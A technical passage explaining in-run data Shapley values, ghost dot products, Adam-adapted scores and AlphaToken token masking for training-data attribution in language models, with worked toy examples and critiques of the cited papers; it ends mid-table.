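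L(wₖ + Δ) ≈ L(wₖ) + g*·Δ + ½ ΔᵀHΔ

A step on S changes the weights by Δ = −η Σ g(z). Substituting this into the utility gives

Uₖ(S) ≈ η Σ g*·g(z) − (η²/2) Σ Σ g(z)ᵀH g(z′)

The single sum runs over the samples in S, and the double sum runs over all ordered pairs of these samples, including each sample paired with itself.

The first-order value keeps only the single sum. Adding z then raises the utility by η g*·g(z), whichever samples are already present. The Shapley value averages this gain over all orders of arrival, and the average of a constant is the constant itself:

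φₖ(z) ≈ η g*·g(z)

A sample has a positive value if its gradient points in broadly the same direction as the validation gradient, because a step that lowers the loss on the sample then also lowers the validation loss.

For the second-order value we also have to divide the double sum. The term that pairs z with itself belongs to z alone. Two different samples z and z′ appear as two ordered pairs, which together contribute −η² g(z)ᵀH g(z′) to the utility once both samples are present. Whichever arrives second receives this contribution, and each is second in half of all orders, so each gets half. Adding up the shares of z gives

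φₖ(z) ≈ η g*·g(z) − (η²/2) g(z)ᵀH Σ g(z′), summed over all z′ in the batch

The one-weight model from the earlier sections illustrates the difference. The training numbers are 2, 4 and 9, the validation number is 6, w starts at 0, and η is 0.1. The training gradients are −2, −4 and −9, the validation gradient is −6, and H is 1. One step on the whole batch lowers the validation loss from 18 to 10.125.

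| Value for the first step | The 2 | The 4 | The 9 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First order | 1.20 | 2.40 | 5.40 | 9.00 |
| Second order | 1.05 | 2.10 | 4.73 | 7.88 |
| Leaving the number out of the step | 0.92 | 1.88 | 4.46 | 7.26 |

The second-order values add up to the true reduction in loss because the loss in this model is exactly quadratic. The first-order total is too high because it doesn't account for how the loss flattens as w approaches 6. Leaving out one number at a time gives a total that is too low, because each number's value then includes all of its interaction with the others instead of half.

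Values can also accumulate after a run has stopped improving. At w = 5 the three training gradients are 3, 1 and −4, which sum to zero, so the weight does not change. But each further step still adds −0.3 to the value of the sample 2, −0.1 to that of the 4 and 0.4 to that of the 9. These additions sum to zero, but the individual values keep growing in magnitude as long as the run continues. Lowering the learning rate over time or using each sample only once limits this growth.

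### Duplicates in a batch

The second-order correction lowers the value of samples that resemble others in the same batch. With m identical copies of a sample and nothing else in the batch, each copy has the value

η g*·g − (η²/2) m gᵀHg

If the curvature gᵀHg is positive, each added copy lowers the value of every copy. In the toy model, a single 9 in the batch has a value of 5.0. The value per copy falls to 4.6 with two copies and 3.4 with five. The first-order value is 5.4 per copy regardless of the number of copies.

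Wang and colleagues say this correction lowers the scores of data with many copies in the training set, but it only compares samples within one batch. Their scoring run on a language model used batches of 16 and about 320,000 sequences. If a document appears twice in such a run and the order is random, the chance that both copies fall into the same batch is about 1 in 21,000. The correction will therefore miss almost all duplicates unless a document has very many copies.

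Copies in different batches lose value for another reason, which the first-order formula also captures. Suppose the toy model trains on one 9 at the first step and another at the second. The first copy has a first-order value of 5.4. It moves w to 0.9, where both gradients are smaller, so the second copy's value is 4.1. Identical samples can thus have different values at different points in the run. This doesn't violate the symmetry axiom, because two samples used at different steps don't make the same contribution to this run's utility.

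### The connection to TracIn

In 2020, before In-Run Data Shapley, Pruthi and colleagues proposed scoring z by summing η g*·g(z) over all steps that used it. This score was the ideal version of their method TracIn, which traces how the loss on a test example changes during training. Wang and colleagues show that the score is also a Shapley value when each step's utility is replaced by its first-order approximation.

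Pruthi and colleagues considered the ideal score computationally infeasible and proposed a cheaper version, TracIn-CP. It uses a few saved checkpoints, computes the gradients of the entire training set at each one, and adds up the results:

TracIn-CP(z) = Σ η_c ∇L(w_c)·∇ℓ(w_c; z), summed over the checkpoints c

This approach uses each checkpoint to represent the training steps around it, assuming that the run visits every sample exactly once between checkpoints. Pruthi and colleagues also restricted their calculation to the network's last linear layer to save memory. Wang and colleagues cite two later findings against this restriction: influences computed from the last layer may be large and cancel each other, and the choice of layers can distort the scores. In-Run Data Shapley instead computes the dot product at every step, using the weights the model had when it trained on the sample.

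### Dot products without separate gradients

Normal training needs only the sum of the gradients in a batch, which graphics processors compute quickly by processing all the samples together. Calculating g*·g(z) directly requires each sample's gradient separately, so a batch of 16 takes 16 runs of backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients by working backwards from the loss through the layers.

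The "ghost dot product" gets the same numbers from one backpropagation. It adapts a trick from research on differential privacy, where developers need the length of every sample's gradient but not the gradient itself. Consider a linear layer, which multiplies an input vector a by a weight matrix W to produce an output s = aW. Let b be the gradient of the sample's loss with respect to s. The gradient with respect to the weight in row i and column j is then aᵢbⱼ. For two samples with vectors a, b and a′, b′, the dot product of their gradients is

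Σᵢ Σⱼ (aᵢbⱼ)(a′ᵢb′ⱼ) = (a·a′)(b·b′)

Suppose a = (1, 2), b = (3, 1), a′ = (2, 1) and b′ = (1, −1). Multiplying the two gradient matrices entry by entry and summing gives 6 − 2 + 6 − 2 = 8. The shortcut multiplies a · a′ = 4 by b · b′ = 2, which also gives 8. The shortcut saves little work for a 2 × 2 matrix, but the largest matrices inside the blocks of GPT-2 Small have 768 rows and 3,072 columns. Multiplying two gradients of that size entry by entry takes about 2.4 million multiplications, whereas the two short dot products take 3,840. Backpropagation computes a and b anyway, and adding up the results for all layers gives the dot product for the whole network.

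For a sequence, the layer's gradient is a sum over token positions, with entries Σₜ aₜᵢbₜⱼ, and the dot product becomes a sum over pairs of positions:

Σₜ Σᵤ (aₜ·a′ᵤ)(bₜ·b′ᵤ)

Here t runs over the positions of the training sample and u over those of the validation sample. Each term belongs to one training position, so the same calculation can also score tokens. To evaluate the sum, a program fills one table with the products aₜ·a′ᵤ and another with the products bₜ·b′ᵤ, multiplies the tables entry by entry, and adds up the results.

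For sequences of length T, the two tables have 2T² entries in total. Using them saves memory only if 2T² is smaller than the number of weights in the layer. Otherwise it is better to write out the two gradients and multiply them. At T = 1,024 the tables have about 2.1 million entries, just below the 2.4 million weights of GPT-2 Small's 768 × 3,072 matrices but well above the 590,000 of its 768 × 768 matrices. Either method needs only one backpropagation.

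The validation sample has to go through the network as well. Wang and colleagues add its loss to the training losses and run backpropagation on the total. One sample's loss doesn't depend on another sample's layer outputs, so every sample keeps its own b. The program reuses only the training samples' stored a and b for the weight update, so the model never trains on the validation data.

The second-order correction requires g(z)ᵀH Σ g(z′). The vector H Σ g(z′) is the same for every z in the batch, and it equals the gradient of g*·Σ g(z′) with respect to the weights when Σ g(z′) is held constant. One more backpropagation therefore computes this vector without forming the Hessian H.

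### Measured cost and accuracy

Wang and colleagues trained GPT-2 Small on one A100 graphics processor at 76.2 samples per second without scoring, 70.5 with first-order scores and 34.4 with second-order scores. First-order scoring lengthens training by about 8%, and second-order scoring makes it take 2.2 times as long. When the scores were calculated directly, training ran at 4.2 and 1.8 samples per second, respectively. The ghost method is 17 to 19 times as fast by these figures, although the paper's text gives a speedup of more than 30 times.

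The overhead is low only if the validation set is small. Adding one validation sample to a batch of 16 increases the work by about 6%, and adding 16 doubles it. Because gradients can be summed, a developer who only wants each training sample's total score across many validation samples needs one dot product per training sample. But every validation sample must still go through the network at every step, unless the developer uses a different small subset each time and accepts some noise.

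In the 2024 version of the paper, Wang and colleagues report that the first-order Taylor approximation predicted the change in GPT-2's validation loss over one step with a relative error below 10%, and the second-order approximation with an error below 4%. In the version published at the ICLR conference in 2025, they omit these percentages and report a rank correlation above 0.94 between the first-order prediction and the true change. They also say that the second-order term brought no notable improvement.

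They also compared the resulting Shapley values with estimates from 1,000 random orders of a batch of 16, recalculating the actual loss each time. At the 3,500th step and a learning rate of 0.0003, the typical error of the first-order values was about 0.0003. At a learning rate of 0.0006, the first-order values had a rank correlation of 0.99 with the sampled values. At 0.005, far above normal for pretraining, the correlation fell to 0.79. First-order values therefore seem accurate enough at ordinary learning rates, and there is little reason to compute the second-order correction.

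These tests check the formulas against hypothetical steps of stochastic gradient descent, but the actual training runs used AdamW, a variant of the Adam optimiser. The scores therefore describe what stochastic gradient descent would have done at each set of weights that an AdamW run passed through. They need not add up to the run's actual reduction in loss, and the small Taylor errors don't measure how much this mismatch matters.

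### Removing negative data from the Pile

Wang and colleagues drew a random subset of about 10 billion tokens from the Pile, a public collection of text for training language models that its creators had already filtered for quality. They trained GPT-2 for 20,000 steps on sequences from it, scoring each sequence against the Pile's validation set. About 16% of the roughly 320,000 sequences in this run had negative second-order values. The paper calls the sequences "training corpora", but each is a single sample of at most 1,024 tokens.

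They then removed the sequences with negative values and trained a new model on the rest for 10,000 steps with the same settings. With either first-order or second-order values, the new model reached a test loss of 3.75 in about 25% fewer steps than the model trained on the original data. Removing data with influence functions, which use only the final model, helped slightly less. In the published version they repeated the experiment with Pythia-410M, a model with 410 million weights, and the loss again fell faster, though they show only a curve and give no percentage.

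Some of the removed data was plainly useless. The lowest scores went to long strings of digits and to symbols left over from faulty web crawling, and many sequences from the Pile's medical papers contained only spaces. Other sequences with negative values looked normal. Wang and colleagues suspect that these differed in subject from the validation set. If so, their scores reflect a poor match with that set rather than poor quality. The same sequences could have positive values with a different validation set.

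The experiment doesn't show that cleaning reduces total computation. If the cleaned run reached the test loss within its 10,000 steps, the original run needed at most about 13,300, so cleaning saved at most about 3,300 steps, while the scoring run took 20,000. Cleaning this way reduces total computation only if someone reuses the cleaned data, for example to train a larger model. The result also covers only early training, since 10,000 steps are 2% of the 500,000 in the paper's longest runs, so it doesn't establish that the cleaned data leads to a better model in the end.

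Zero is also a lenient threshold. A positive value means that a step did better with the sample than without it. But a developer with a fixed number of steps would replace a removed sample with another, so a sample is worth keeping only if it is better than its replacement. Much of the remaining 84% might fail that stricter test. However, a high threshold brings back the problems with selection from the previous section.

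A small image experiment in the paper illustrates those problems. Wang and colleagues took 1,000 images, 10% of them mislabelled, valued them with several methods, and retrained a classifier on the highest-scoring images. Training on the top 20% by first-order in-run value gave 34.4% accuracy, compared with 35.0% for a random 20%. Training on the top 60% gave 54.1%, compared with 52.5% for a random 60%. In-run values were better at finding the wrong labels than retraining-based Shapley values estimated from 1,000 trainings. They ranked a mislabelled image below a correct one with probability 0.68, compared with 0.58 for the retraining-based values and 0.76 for a nearest-neighbour Shapley value.

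### Scores for the Adam optimiser

Adam keeps two running averages for every weight, one of past gradients (m) and one of their squares (v). With g as the current batch's gradient, it updates them as

mₖ = β₁mₖ₋₁ + (1 − β₁)g and vₖ = β₂vₖ₋₁ + (1 − β₂)g²

and moves each weight by −η mₖ/(√vₖ + ε), where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. It also corrects both averages for starting at zero. The square root breaks the derivation above, because a sample's effect on the step now depends on the other samples even if the validation loss is perfectly linear.

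The first step of the toy model is an extreme case because Adam has no gradient history yet. The corrected averages are g and g², so Adam moves w by η in the direction that lowers the training loss, however large the gradient is. Any non-empty selection from 2, 4 and 9 moves w from 0 to 0.1. The three numbers are therefore interchangeable, and each should get a third of the credit. The formula for stochastic gradient descent would instead give 60% to the 9 and 13% to the 2.

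Later in training, the main difference is that Adam takes relatively small steps for weights whose gradients have been large. This can change the sign of a score. Suppose there are two weights, the validation gradient is (1, 1), and a sample's gradient is (1, −0.05). Their dot product is 0.95, so the sample seems helpful. If the values of √v are 10 and 0.1, Adam divides the two terms by these values, and the sum becomes 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4. The sample is harmful under Adam because its small negative gradient is on the weight for which Adam takes relatively large steps.

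Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer*, derive a score that takes this into account. They assume that the averages from before the step are fixed, whichever samples the step uses. Writing A for √vₖ₋₁ + ε, they replace the new denominator by a first-order expansion:

1/(√vₖ + ε) ≈ 1/A − c g²/(2A³)

where c depends on β₂ and the step number. Multiplying this by the new average of gradients, c₁mₖ₋₁ + c₂g, gives several terms. They keep only those that are constant or linear in the sample's gradient, which leaves

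φₖ(z) ≈ η g*·(c₁mₖ₋₁/A) + η g*·(c₂g(z)/A)

with the signs flipped as before and all divisions done weight by weight. They call this the linearized ghost approximation. The term with g² has dropped out, so the result is the same as if one had treated Adam's denominator as a constant from the start. The last part is a dot product between the sample's gradient and a rescaled validation gradient. A program can compute it for the whole batch without writing out a gradient for each sample.

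The first part of the formula is the same for every sample in the batch, so it doesn't affect their ranking within a step. But it credits each sample with the full effect of the momentum mₖ₋₁, which would have moved the weights without any of them. A strict Shapley calculation with fixed averages would cancel this part, since it is present before and after a sample is added. Including it can change which samples have negative values, and stops the values from adding up to the fall in loss.

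Momentum also delays a sample's effect. After the first steps, with the common setting β₁ = 0.9, only about a tenth of a sample's gradient enters the step taken on its batch. The rest enters later steps through m, and the formula attributes it to the samples in those later batches. As long as the validation gradient and A change slowly, the delayed part is roughly proportional to the immediate part, so the main effect is that all scores are too small by a similar factor.

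The Adam version is nearly as efficient as the original. In a test with GPT-2 Small, again on one A100, Ding and colleagues found that scoring slowed ordinary AdamW training by 5%, from 92.4 to 87.9 samples per second. Peak memory use barely changed, at 5.2 gigabytes. Calculating a separate Adam update for every sample cut the speed to 25.6 samples per second and required 13 gigabytes.

### How badly do the older scores fit Adam?

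Ding and colleagues report several correlations to show that scores based on stochastic gradient descent (SGD) fail under Adam. The correlations range from 0.06 to 0.84 because they measure different things.

| Correlation | What it compares |
|---|---|
| 0.06 | Retraining-based Shapley values of the same data under SGD and under Adam |
| 0.11 | SGD-based scores and true contributions under Adam, according to the abstract |
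| 0.74 | SGD-based scores and true changes in utility, according to the list of contributions |
| 0.84 | SGD-based scores and the measured effects of single Adam steps, in the experiments |
| 0.999 | Adam-based scores and the same measured effects |

The figure of 0.06 comes from retraining on random subsets with each optimiser, without using in-run scores. It suggests that a sample's value depends strongly on the optimiser. But retraining-based estimates are noisy, so two sets could disagree even with the same optimiser. The comparison doesn't include a repeat with the same optimiser, so part of the disagreement may be noise.

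The 0.11 correlation is harder to trace, but it probably comes from a plot that the caption and the text describe differently. According to the caption, the plot compares SGD-based scores with true effects under Adam, but according to the text, it compares scores from two separate training runs, one with each optimiser. If the text is right, the two sets of scores come from models with different weights, and the low correlation reflects both the formula and those weights.

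The 0.74 appears only in the paper's introduction, and the corresponding experiment gives 0.84. It is the most direct test of the formula, because it compares both kinds of score with actual Adam steps within a single run. A correlation of 0.84 means that the SGD-based scores are distorted but still carry a good deal of information. That fits the Pile experiment, where SGD-based scores from an AdamW run identified data worth removing. The correlation for SGD-based scores also varied more across learning rates from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻³, while the correlation for Adam-based scores stayed above 0.96.

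The ghost approximation adds some error to the Adam-based scores. In a check with 50 samples, its results had a correlation of 0.98 with the exact formula overall, but only 0.75 in the first ten steps. Early on, Adam has few past gradients to average, so a sample's own gradient strongly affects the denominator, which the approximation holds fixed. The loss usually falls fastest near the start, so these few steps may account for a disproportionate share of a sample's value.

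Ding and colleagues also tested whether the scores help choose which data to remove. They trained DistilBERT, a small language model, to judge the sentiment of 5,000 sentences, removed part of the data, and retrained. With AdamW, accuracy was 88.8% after removing the lowest-scoring 10% and 87.0% after removing a random 10%. At 20% the figures were 87.2% and 86.8%, and at 30% they were 86.8% and 86.0%. The validation set had only 872 sentences, so the gap at 20% amounts to about three sentences, averaged over three runs.

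They repeated the test with SGD for both scoring and retraining. Accuracy was lower throughout. They take this as evidence that SGD-based scores are less reliable, but it may simply reflect worse training with SGD. Removing the lowest-scoring data in fact beat random removal by 2.6 to 5.2 percentage points, a wider margin than with AdamW. Showing that the older scores mislead developers who use Adam would require removing data by SGD-based scores and retraining with Adam, which this test didn't do.

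### Choosing the target in advance

Both versions of the method compute scores while the model trains, so the target must be available before training starts. A standard benchmark or a fixed validation set meets this requirement. But someone who wants to know which training data led to a particular answer usually has that answer only after the model is in use. Storing every sample's gradient for later isn't practical, since each one has as many entries as the model has weights, which is 124 million for GPT-2 Small.

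As a workaround, Wang and colleagues suggest saving checkpoints during the run and using them to approximate the in-run values, as TracIn-CP does. When a new target arrives, one computes its gradient at each checkpoint and takes the dot product with each training sample's gradient at the same checkpoint. This requires processing the whole training set once per checkpoint. With five checkpoints and a run that used each sample once, it takes about as much computation as five training runs. A later target requires repeating the calculation unless one stores compressed gradients.

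The result also depends on which checkpoints one saves. In the toy model, the first-order value of the 2 is 1.2 per step at w = 0 and −0.3 per step at w = 5, so it would look helpful if one used only the early checkpoint and harmful if one used only the late one. Wang and colleagues warn that the choice can matter a great deal and that it is unclear which checkpoints to pick.

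## Splitting an in-run value among tokens

Valuing tokens by retraining is impractical even for a small dataset. In-run values, however, can be extended to tokens with little extra computation, because a sample enters the in-run formulas only through its gradient, which is a sum over its tokens.

### Token loss terms as players

Take the same training step as before, but let the players be the loss terms of all the tokens in the batch. Leaving out a player means masking that loss term. Write g(u) for the gradient of loss term u and G for the sum of all gradients in the batch. The derivation goes through unchanged and gives

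φ(u) ≈ η g*·g(u) to first order, and

φ(u) ≈ η g*·g(u) − (η²/2) g(u)ᵀHG to second order

*AlphaToken* (Liu, Wu and Du, 2026) derives the first-order version this way. Both expressions are linear in g(u), because g*, H and G are the same whether we divide the batch into samples or tokens. Summing either expression over a sample's tokens replaces g(u) with the sample's gradient, which gives exactly the sample's value.

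Shapley values add up like this whenever tokens interact at most in pairs, as they do in a second-order expansion. The true loss also has higher-order interactions, so exact Shapley values for the step would agree only approximately.

The split also depends on how the program handles masked tokens. If it averages the loss over the tokens that remain, masking one token gives the others more weight, and the formulas no longer describe the step. Under Adam, the part of Ding and colleagues' linearized score that depends on the sample's gradient splits in the same way. But giving each token their flat credit for past momentum would count the momentum a thousand times in a sample of a thousand tokens, so token scores have to leave that credit out.

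### Loss terms and positions

A sample's gradient also splits by position, and the two splits can rank tokens very differently. Consider the text "chien means dog". The model predicts "chien" from a start marker, "means" from the position of "chien", and "dog" from the position of "means". Suppose that each position's contributions to the gradients of the three losses have the following dot products with the validation gradient:

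| Position | Loss on "chien" | Loss on "means" | Loss on "dog" | Position score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start marker | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| "chien" | – | −1 | 4 | 3 |
| "means" | – | – | 2 | 2 |
| Loss-term score | 1 | −1 | 6 | 6 |

Each column sums to the score of a loss term, and each row sums to the score of a position. Both sets of scores add up to 6, the sample's total. Masking the loss on "dog" would remove all 6 units in its column, including the 4 that arise at the position of "chien". The position of "chien" has a score of 3 because its effect on predicting "dog" outweighs its effect on predicting "means".

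The loss-term score predicts the effect of masking a token's loss term. The position score measures what would happen if the update kept every loss term but left out the part of each layer's gradient that arises at one position. No ordinary change to the data corresponds to this omission.

The ghost dot product needs only a small change to produce position scores. For a sequence, Wang and colleagues sum the products (aₜ·a′ᵤ)(bₜ·b′ᵤ) over training positions t and validation positions u, where a is a layer's input and b is the error signal at its output. Summing over u alone leaves a score for each training position. The error signal bₜ combines the loss on the token predicted from position t with the losses on all later tokens. Liu and colleagues write the same score in their dattri-LLM library as bₜᵀRaₜ, where R is the layer's validation gradient arranged as a matrix. Replacing g* with g*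 − (η/2)HG in R gives the second-order version. Storing the scores is also feasible, since the scoring run on the Pile processed about 328 million tokens, whose scores would take up 1.3 gigabytes at four bytes each.

Loss-term scores need a different calculation, because backpropagation merges the losses before they reach most layers. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse et al.) describes a shortcut for influence functions that also works for in-run values. The product g*·∇ℓₜ is the rate at which token t's loss changes as the weights move in the direction g*. One can therefore estimate it by computing every token's loss at w and at w + αg*, for a small α, and dividing the differences by α. The second set of losses requires only one more forward pass, however many tokens there are. But this method requires computing g* first, and enough numerical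 precision to subtract two nearly equal losses.

Liu and colleagues give examples of position scores from Pythia-410M. In one, the model has to predict "shrimp" after "caridean" in a sentence about what a stingray eats, and the training paragraph contains "caridean shrimp". With plain gradient dot products, the highest scores went to "ts" (the end of "hunts"), "mask" and two occurrences of "of", and "shrimp" came sixth. When they adjusted the validation gradient for curvature, the scores concentrated on "of caridean", the context from which the model predicts "shrimp". These are selected examples, but they suggest that unadjusted scores for single positions can be noisy even when a paragraph's total is informative.

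### Deleting the word itself

Neither split gives the effect of deleting a word from the text. Without "chien", the model has to predict "dog" from "means" alone. This changes the loss on "dog" and its gradient, and training on the altered text might teach the model something useless. The table contains no information about these new gradients because both splits use activations, attention weights and error signals from the text with "chien" in it.

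The scores for "chien" are 1 for its loss term and 3 for its position, but their sum isn't the effect of deleting the word, because both scores measure updates on the original text. Grosse and colleagues get closer to that effect by slightly rescaling the word's embedding and measuring how the sample's gradient changes. Their method takes two backward passes for all the tokens together. It is still a local estimate, so using it for complete removal assumes that the effect stays proportional to the change in scale until the embedding reaches zero.

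### Two documents and eight tokens

A small example shows what a document's total can hide. Let the learning rate be 0.1, the validation gradient (1, 0) and the Hessian the identity matrix. A batch has two documents with four tokens each:

- Document A has token gradients (6, 1), (3, 0), (−2, −1) and (−5, 1), which sum to (2, 1).
- Document B has token gradients (4, 0), (−1, 1), (−3, −1) and (−1, 0), which sum to (−1, 0).

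For a summed gradient G, the first-order prediction of the fall in validation loss is 0.1 times the first entry of G. The second-order prediction subtracts 0.005 times the squared length of G from that value.

| Tokens in the step | Summed gradient | First-order prediction | Second-order prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight | (1, 1) | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Document A only | (2, 1) | 0.20 | 0.175 |
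| Tokens with positive values only | (13, 1) | 1.30 | 0.45 |

Document A has a first-order value of 0.20, the sum of its token values of 0.6, 0.3, −0.2 and −0.5. Document B has a value of −0.10, but one of its tokens has a value of 0.4, twice the total for A. A developer who can only drop whole documents loses that token by dropping B and keeps A's two harmful tokens. Masking by token gives a predicted fall of 0.45, compared with 0.175 for dropping B.

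The first-order forecast of 1.30 is far too high. The most any step can lower the loss in this model is 0.50, by moving exactly one unit along the first weight, and the three positive tokens overshoot by moving it 1.3 units. With all eight tokens, positive and negative gradients mostly cancel, and curvature reduces the improvement by only 0.01. Masking the negative tokens removes that cancellation, and the reduction rises to 0.85.

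Second-order values computed before selection don't solve the problem. In the full batch, the three positive tokens have second-order values of 0.565, 0.285 and 0.38. These add up to 1.23, still nearly three times the 0.45 that a step on those tokens alone would achieve. Putting back B's third token, whose value is negative, would increase the fall from 0.45 to 0.50, so the sign of a token's value in the full batch doesn't determine whether to keep it once other tokens are gone. Lowering the learning rate to about 0.076 instead would work almost as well as putting the token back.

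Steps in real training are much smaller relative to the curvature, so the error should be smaller too. But the published accuracy checks don't cover tokens selected because their gradients all point the same way. Wang and colleagues tested their Taylor approximations on 20 random subsets of a batch of samples.

Noise also makes the scores of the selected tokens too optimistic. If every token has a true value of zero and the scores are normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ, the tokens with positive scores average about 0.8σ, even though training on them achieves nothing. A small validation batch makes such noise more likely.

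Some evidence from a real model suggests that a document-level gradient can hide a few important tokens. Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, trained a model with 1.5 billion weights to respond to one made-up word, "frobnitz", with another, "QZXBT". A short supervised warm-up taught the link, and reinforcement learning then rewarded it. In three runs, the gradient of the "QZXBT" tokens had a cosine similarity of 0.23, 0.11 and 0.30 with a target gradient built from the word's normal place in responses. Gradients of whole responses were much less reliable. After Nautiyal controlled for fluency, they ranked a response with "QZXBT" above one without it with probability 0.49, 0.62 and 0.63, where 0.5 is chance. With new responses from the second model, the probability fell from 0.62 to 0.53.

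In the toy example the tokens cancel each other out, but here the rest of a long response outweighs a few tokens. Some alignment was to be expected, since the token gradient and the target both involve predicting "QZXBT". But when Nautiyal built the target by placing the word at the start of a reply, the similarities fell to −0.03, 0.00 and −0.11. So a token score can fail because the target has the right word in the wrong context.

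### How AlphaToken scores a token

Liu, Wu and Du built AlphaToken for the training that follows pretraining, when developers adapt a model to a task or to human preferences. At each step they score the tokens of the responses in the batch and mask the loss terms of the lowest-scoring half. The score rewards learning the new task and keeping old abilities. For each of these objectives, it has a direct term for the token's own prediction and a causal term for its effect on later predictions:

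score = direct target term + causal target term + λ (direct retention term + causal retention term)

They set λ to 1.5. The target gradient comes from 32 examples held out of the training data. To save computation, they compute the terms only in the last three of the network's transformer blocks, which are repeated groups of attention and other layers.

The direct target term is a ghost dot product, (aₜ·a′ᵥ)(bₜ·b′ᵥ), averaged over the validation tokens v and summed over layers. For the causal target term, they look at the next 32 positions k and add up

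α (aₜ·a′ᵥ)(bₖ·b′ᵥ)

where α is the attention weight that position k gives to position t. This formula is an approximation. An attention layer's output at k is a weighted average of value vectors from k and earlier positions. A change at t alters both its value vector and the attention weights, but the causal term includes only the change in the value vector.

Liu, Wu and Du prove that the omitted part is at most

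(C/√d) α ‖vₜ − oₖ‖

where d is the dimension of an attention head, vₜ is the value vector from t and oₖ is the attention output at k. The constant C depends on the key weights and the lengths of the query vectors. The bound goes to zero when k ignores t, and also when k attends only to t, because oₖ then equals vₜ.

The first of these limits doesn't guarantee a small relative error when attention is weak, because the part they keep is also proportional to α. Relative errors can change a ranking. The factor 1/√d may not help much either, since longer queries in larger heads can offset it. They checked the approximation by plotting attention weights against the distance between vₜ and oₖ, and found few pairs with large values of both. This supports a small absolute error, but the plot doesn't compare the approximation with exact causal scores.

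### A stand-in for old abilities

Developers who fine-tune a model usually don't have its pretraining data, so they can't calculate a validation gradient for everything it already does well. Liu, Wu and Du instead penalise movement away from the original weights w₀:

J(w) = ½ (w − w₀)ᵀF(w − w₀)

F is a diagonal approximation of the Fisher information, which describes how sensitive a model's predictions are to each weight. It is estimated once, before training, by having the original model answer 1,000 prompts from the new task and averaging the squared gradients of the log-probabilities of its answers. The gradient of J is F(w − w₀), so it is largest for sensitive weights that have moved far from w₀.

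For example, suppose a weight with sensitivity 4 has moved from 1.0 to 1.5, so the gradient of J is 2. A token with a gradient of 3 on this weight would push it back down and has a retention term of 2 × 3 = 6, while a token with a gradient of −3 would push it further away and has a retention term of −6. At the first step the weights haven't moved, so the retention terms are zero and a token's value depends only on the new task.

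The proxy can differ from the true gradient of the lost abilities for several reasons. The original weights may not be a minimum for those abilities, the diagonal matrix ignores all interactions between weights, and coding prompts may use different weights from questions about science or common sense. Liu, Wu and Du bound these errors, but computing the bounds requires data on the old abilities. To check the proxy directly, they computed the true gradient on 32 examples from four general benchmarks and found that the resulting scores correlated strongly with the proxy scores.

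Including the proxy raised Llama-3.2-3B's average accuracy on general benchmarks from 43.2% to 45.5% but slightly lowered its coding accuracy, from 44.4% to 44.0%. A more detailed approximation of the Fisher matrix added less than 0.1 percentage points to either score and made scoring and training 28% slower.

### Is the gradient of a token rank one?

The efficient formulas in *AlphaToken* depend on the claim that, in any linear layer, the gradient of one token's loss is a rank-one matrix, meaning the product of a column vector and a row vector. Here the two vectors are the error signal and the layer's input at one position. The claim is true of one position's contribution to the gradient, but generally false of the gradient of one token's loss.

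In the table for "chien means dog", the position of "chien" contributes 4 to the loss on "dog", and the position of "means" contributes 2. Each position contributes a rank-one matrix to the gradient, so the gradient of the loss on "dog" can have rank two, and that of the loss on the hundredth token can have rank one hundred. A loss term's gradient is rank one only where no later attention can carry information between positions. This is true of the query and output projections and the feed-forward layers in the last block, but not of that block's key and value projections or any linear layer in the other two blocks that Liu, Wu and Du score.

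Read charitably, the direct term covers only a position's effect on its own prediction, which is 1, −1 and 2 in the table. The causal term would then add the position's effects on later predictions, and the total would be the position score, which is 1, 3 and 2. This split is consistent, and the rank-one formula holds for every part of it.

However, Liu, Wu and Du take their error signals from one joint backward pass over the training and validation examples, so each position's signal already includes all later losses. The direct term for "chien" would then be 3 instead of −1, and adding the causal term of 4 would bring its score to 7. The three scores would add up to 10, although the sample's total is 6. Getting the separate signals would require one backward pass per token, or a backward pass that blocks gradients between positions.

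Even the charitable reading doesn't match what masking does. Masking the label "means" removes a loss term with a score of −1, so the step should improve. But the position from which the model predicts "means" has a score of 3, so the method would probably keep the label. Masking the label wouldn't remove the benefit for "dog", because "chien" remains in the text either way. The loss-term score is the right one for predicting the effect of a mask, and no separate causal term belongs in it.

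AlphaToken's scores also use plain gradient dot products, although Liu, Wu and Du train with AdamW. The theory therefore supports the scores only loosely, and the main evidence for them is experimental. This mismatch with the optimizer would be fairly easy to correct. Liu, Wu and Du already compute bₜᵀVaₜ for the retention term, where V is a fixed matrix for each layer, and the same operation would work with a validation gradient rescaled for Adam in place of V.

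### Masking in fine-tuning and preference optimization

For supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce given responses, Liu, Wu and Du rank all the response tokens in a batch by score and train on the top 50%. Because the cutoff is a fixed fraction, the method discards some helpful tokens when most of the batch is helpful and keeps some harmful ones when most of it is harmful.

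They also use the scores in direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of a preferred and a rejected response. DPO compares how much the model has raised the log-probability of each response relative to a reference model. Let s be β times the difference between these two changes, where β is a constant. The loss is −log σ(s), with σ the logistic function, and its gradient is

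βσ(−s) [∇(−log p(preferred)) − ∇(−log p(rejected))]

The log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, so the gradient splits into per-token terms once the factor βσ(−s) is fixed. The loss does not split this way, because s depends on both complete responses. Liu, Wu and Du compute βσ(−s) from the unmasked responses, then keep the top half of the tokens in the preferred responses and, separately, the top half in the rejected ones. Training raises the probability of the kept tokens in preferred responses and lowers it for those in rejected ones.

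Masking tokens also generally requires a separate backward pass, which dropping a whole sample does not. After backpropagation, a program can drop a sample by leaving its stored signals out of the update. It can't drop a single loss term this way, because the signals at earlier positions already contain that term.

### Results

Liu, Wu and Du tested Llama-3.2-3B, Gemma-3-4B and Qwen-3.5-9B. For supervised fine-tuning, they used Magicoder, a set of 75,000 coding instructions with solutions, and measured coding on the HumanEval benchmark. Their overall score averages the coding result and the mean accuracy on four benchmarks of general ability. For preference optimization, they trained each model first on conversations and then on about 64,000 response pairs. The overall score for preference optimization averages general ability and the model's win rate on two tests in which another model judges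 the answers.

Fine-tuning experiments compared AlphaToken with seven other methods, including LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights, and LESS, which selects whole samples by gradient similarity. Of the seven, ssToken, another token-selection method, performed best on every model. Preference optimization experiments compared AlphaToken with ordinary DPO and three methods that select or weight tokens, of which ConfPO performed best overall.

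| Overall score | Llama-3.2-3B | Gemma-3-4B | Qwen-3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
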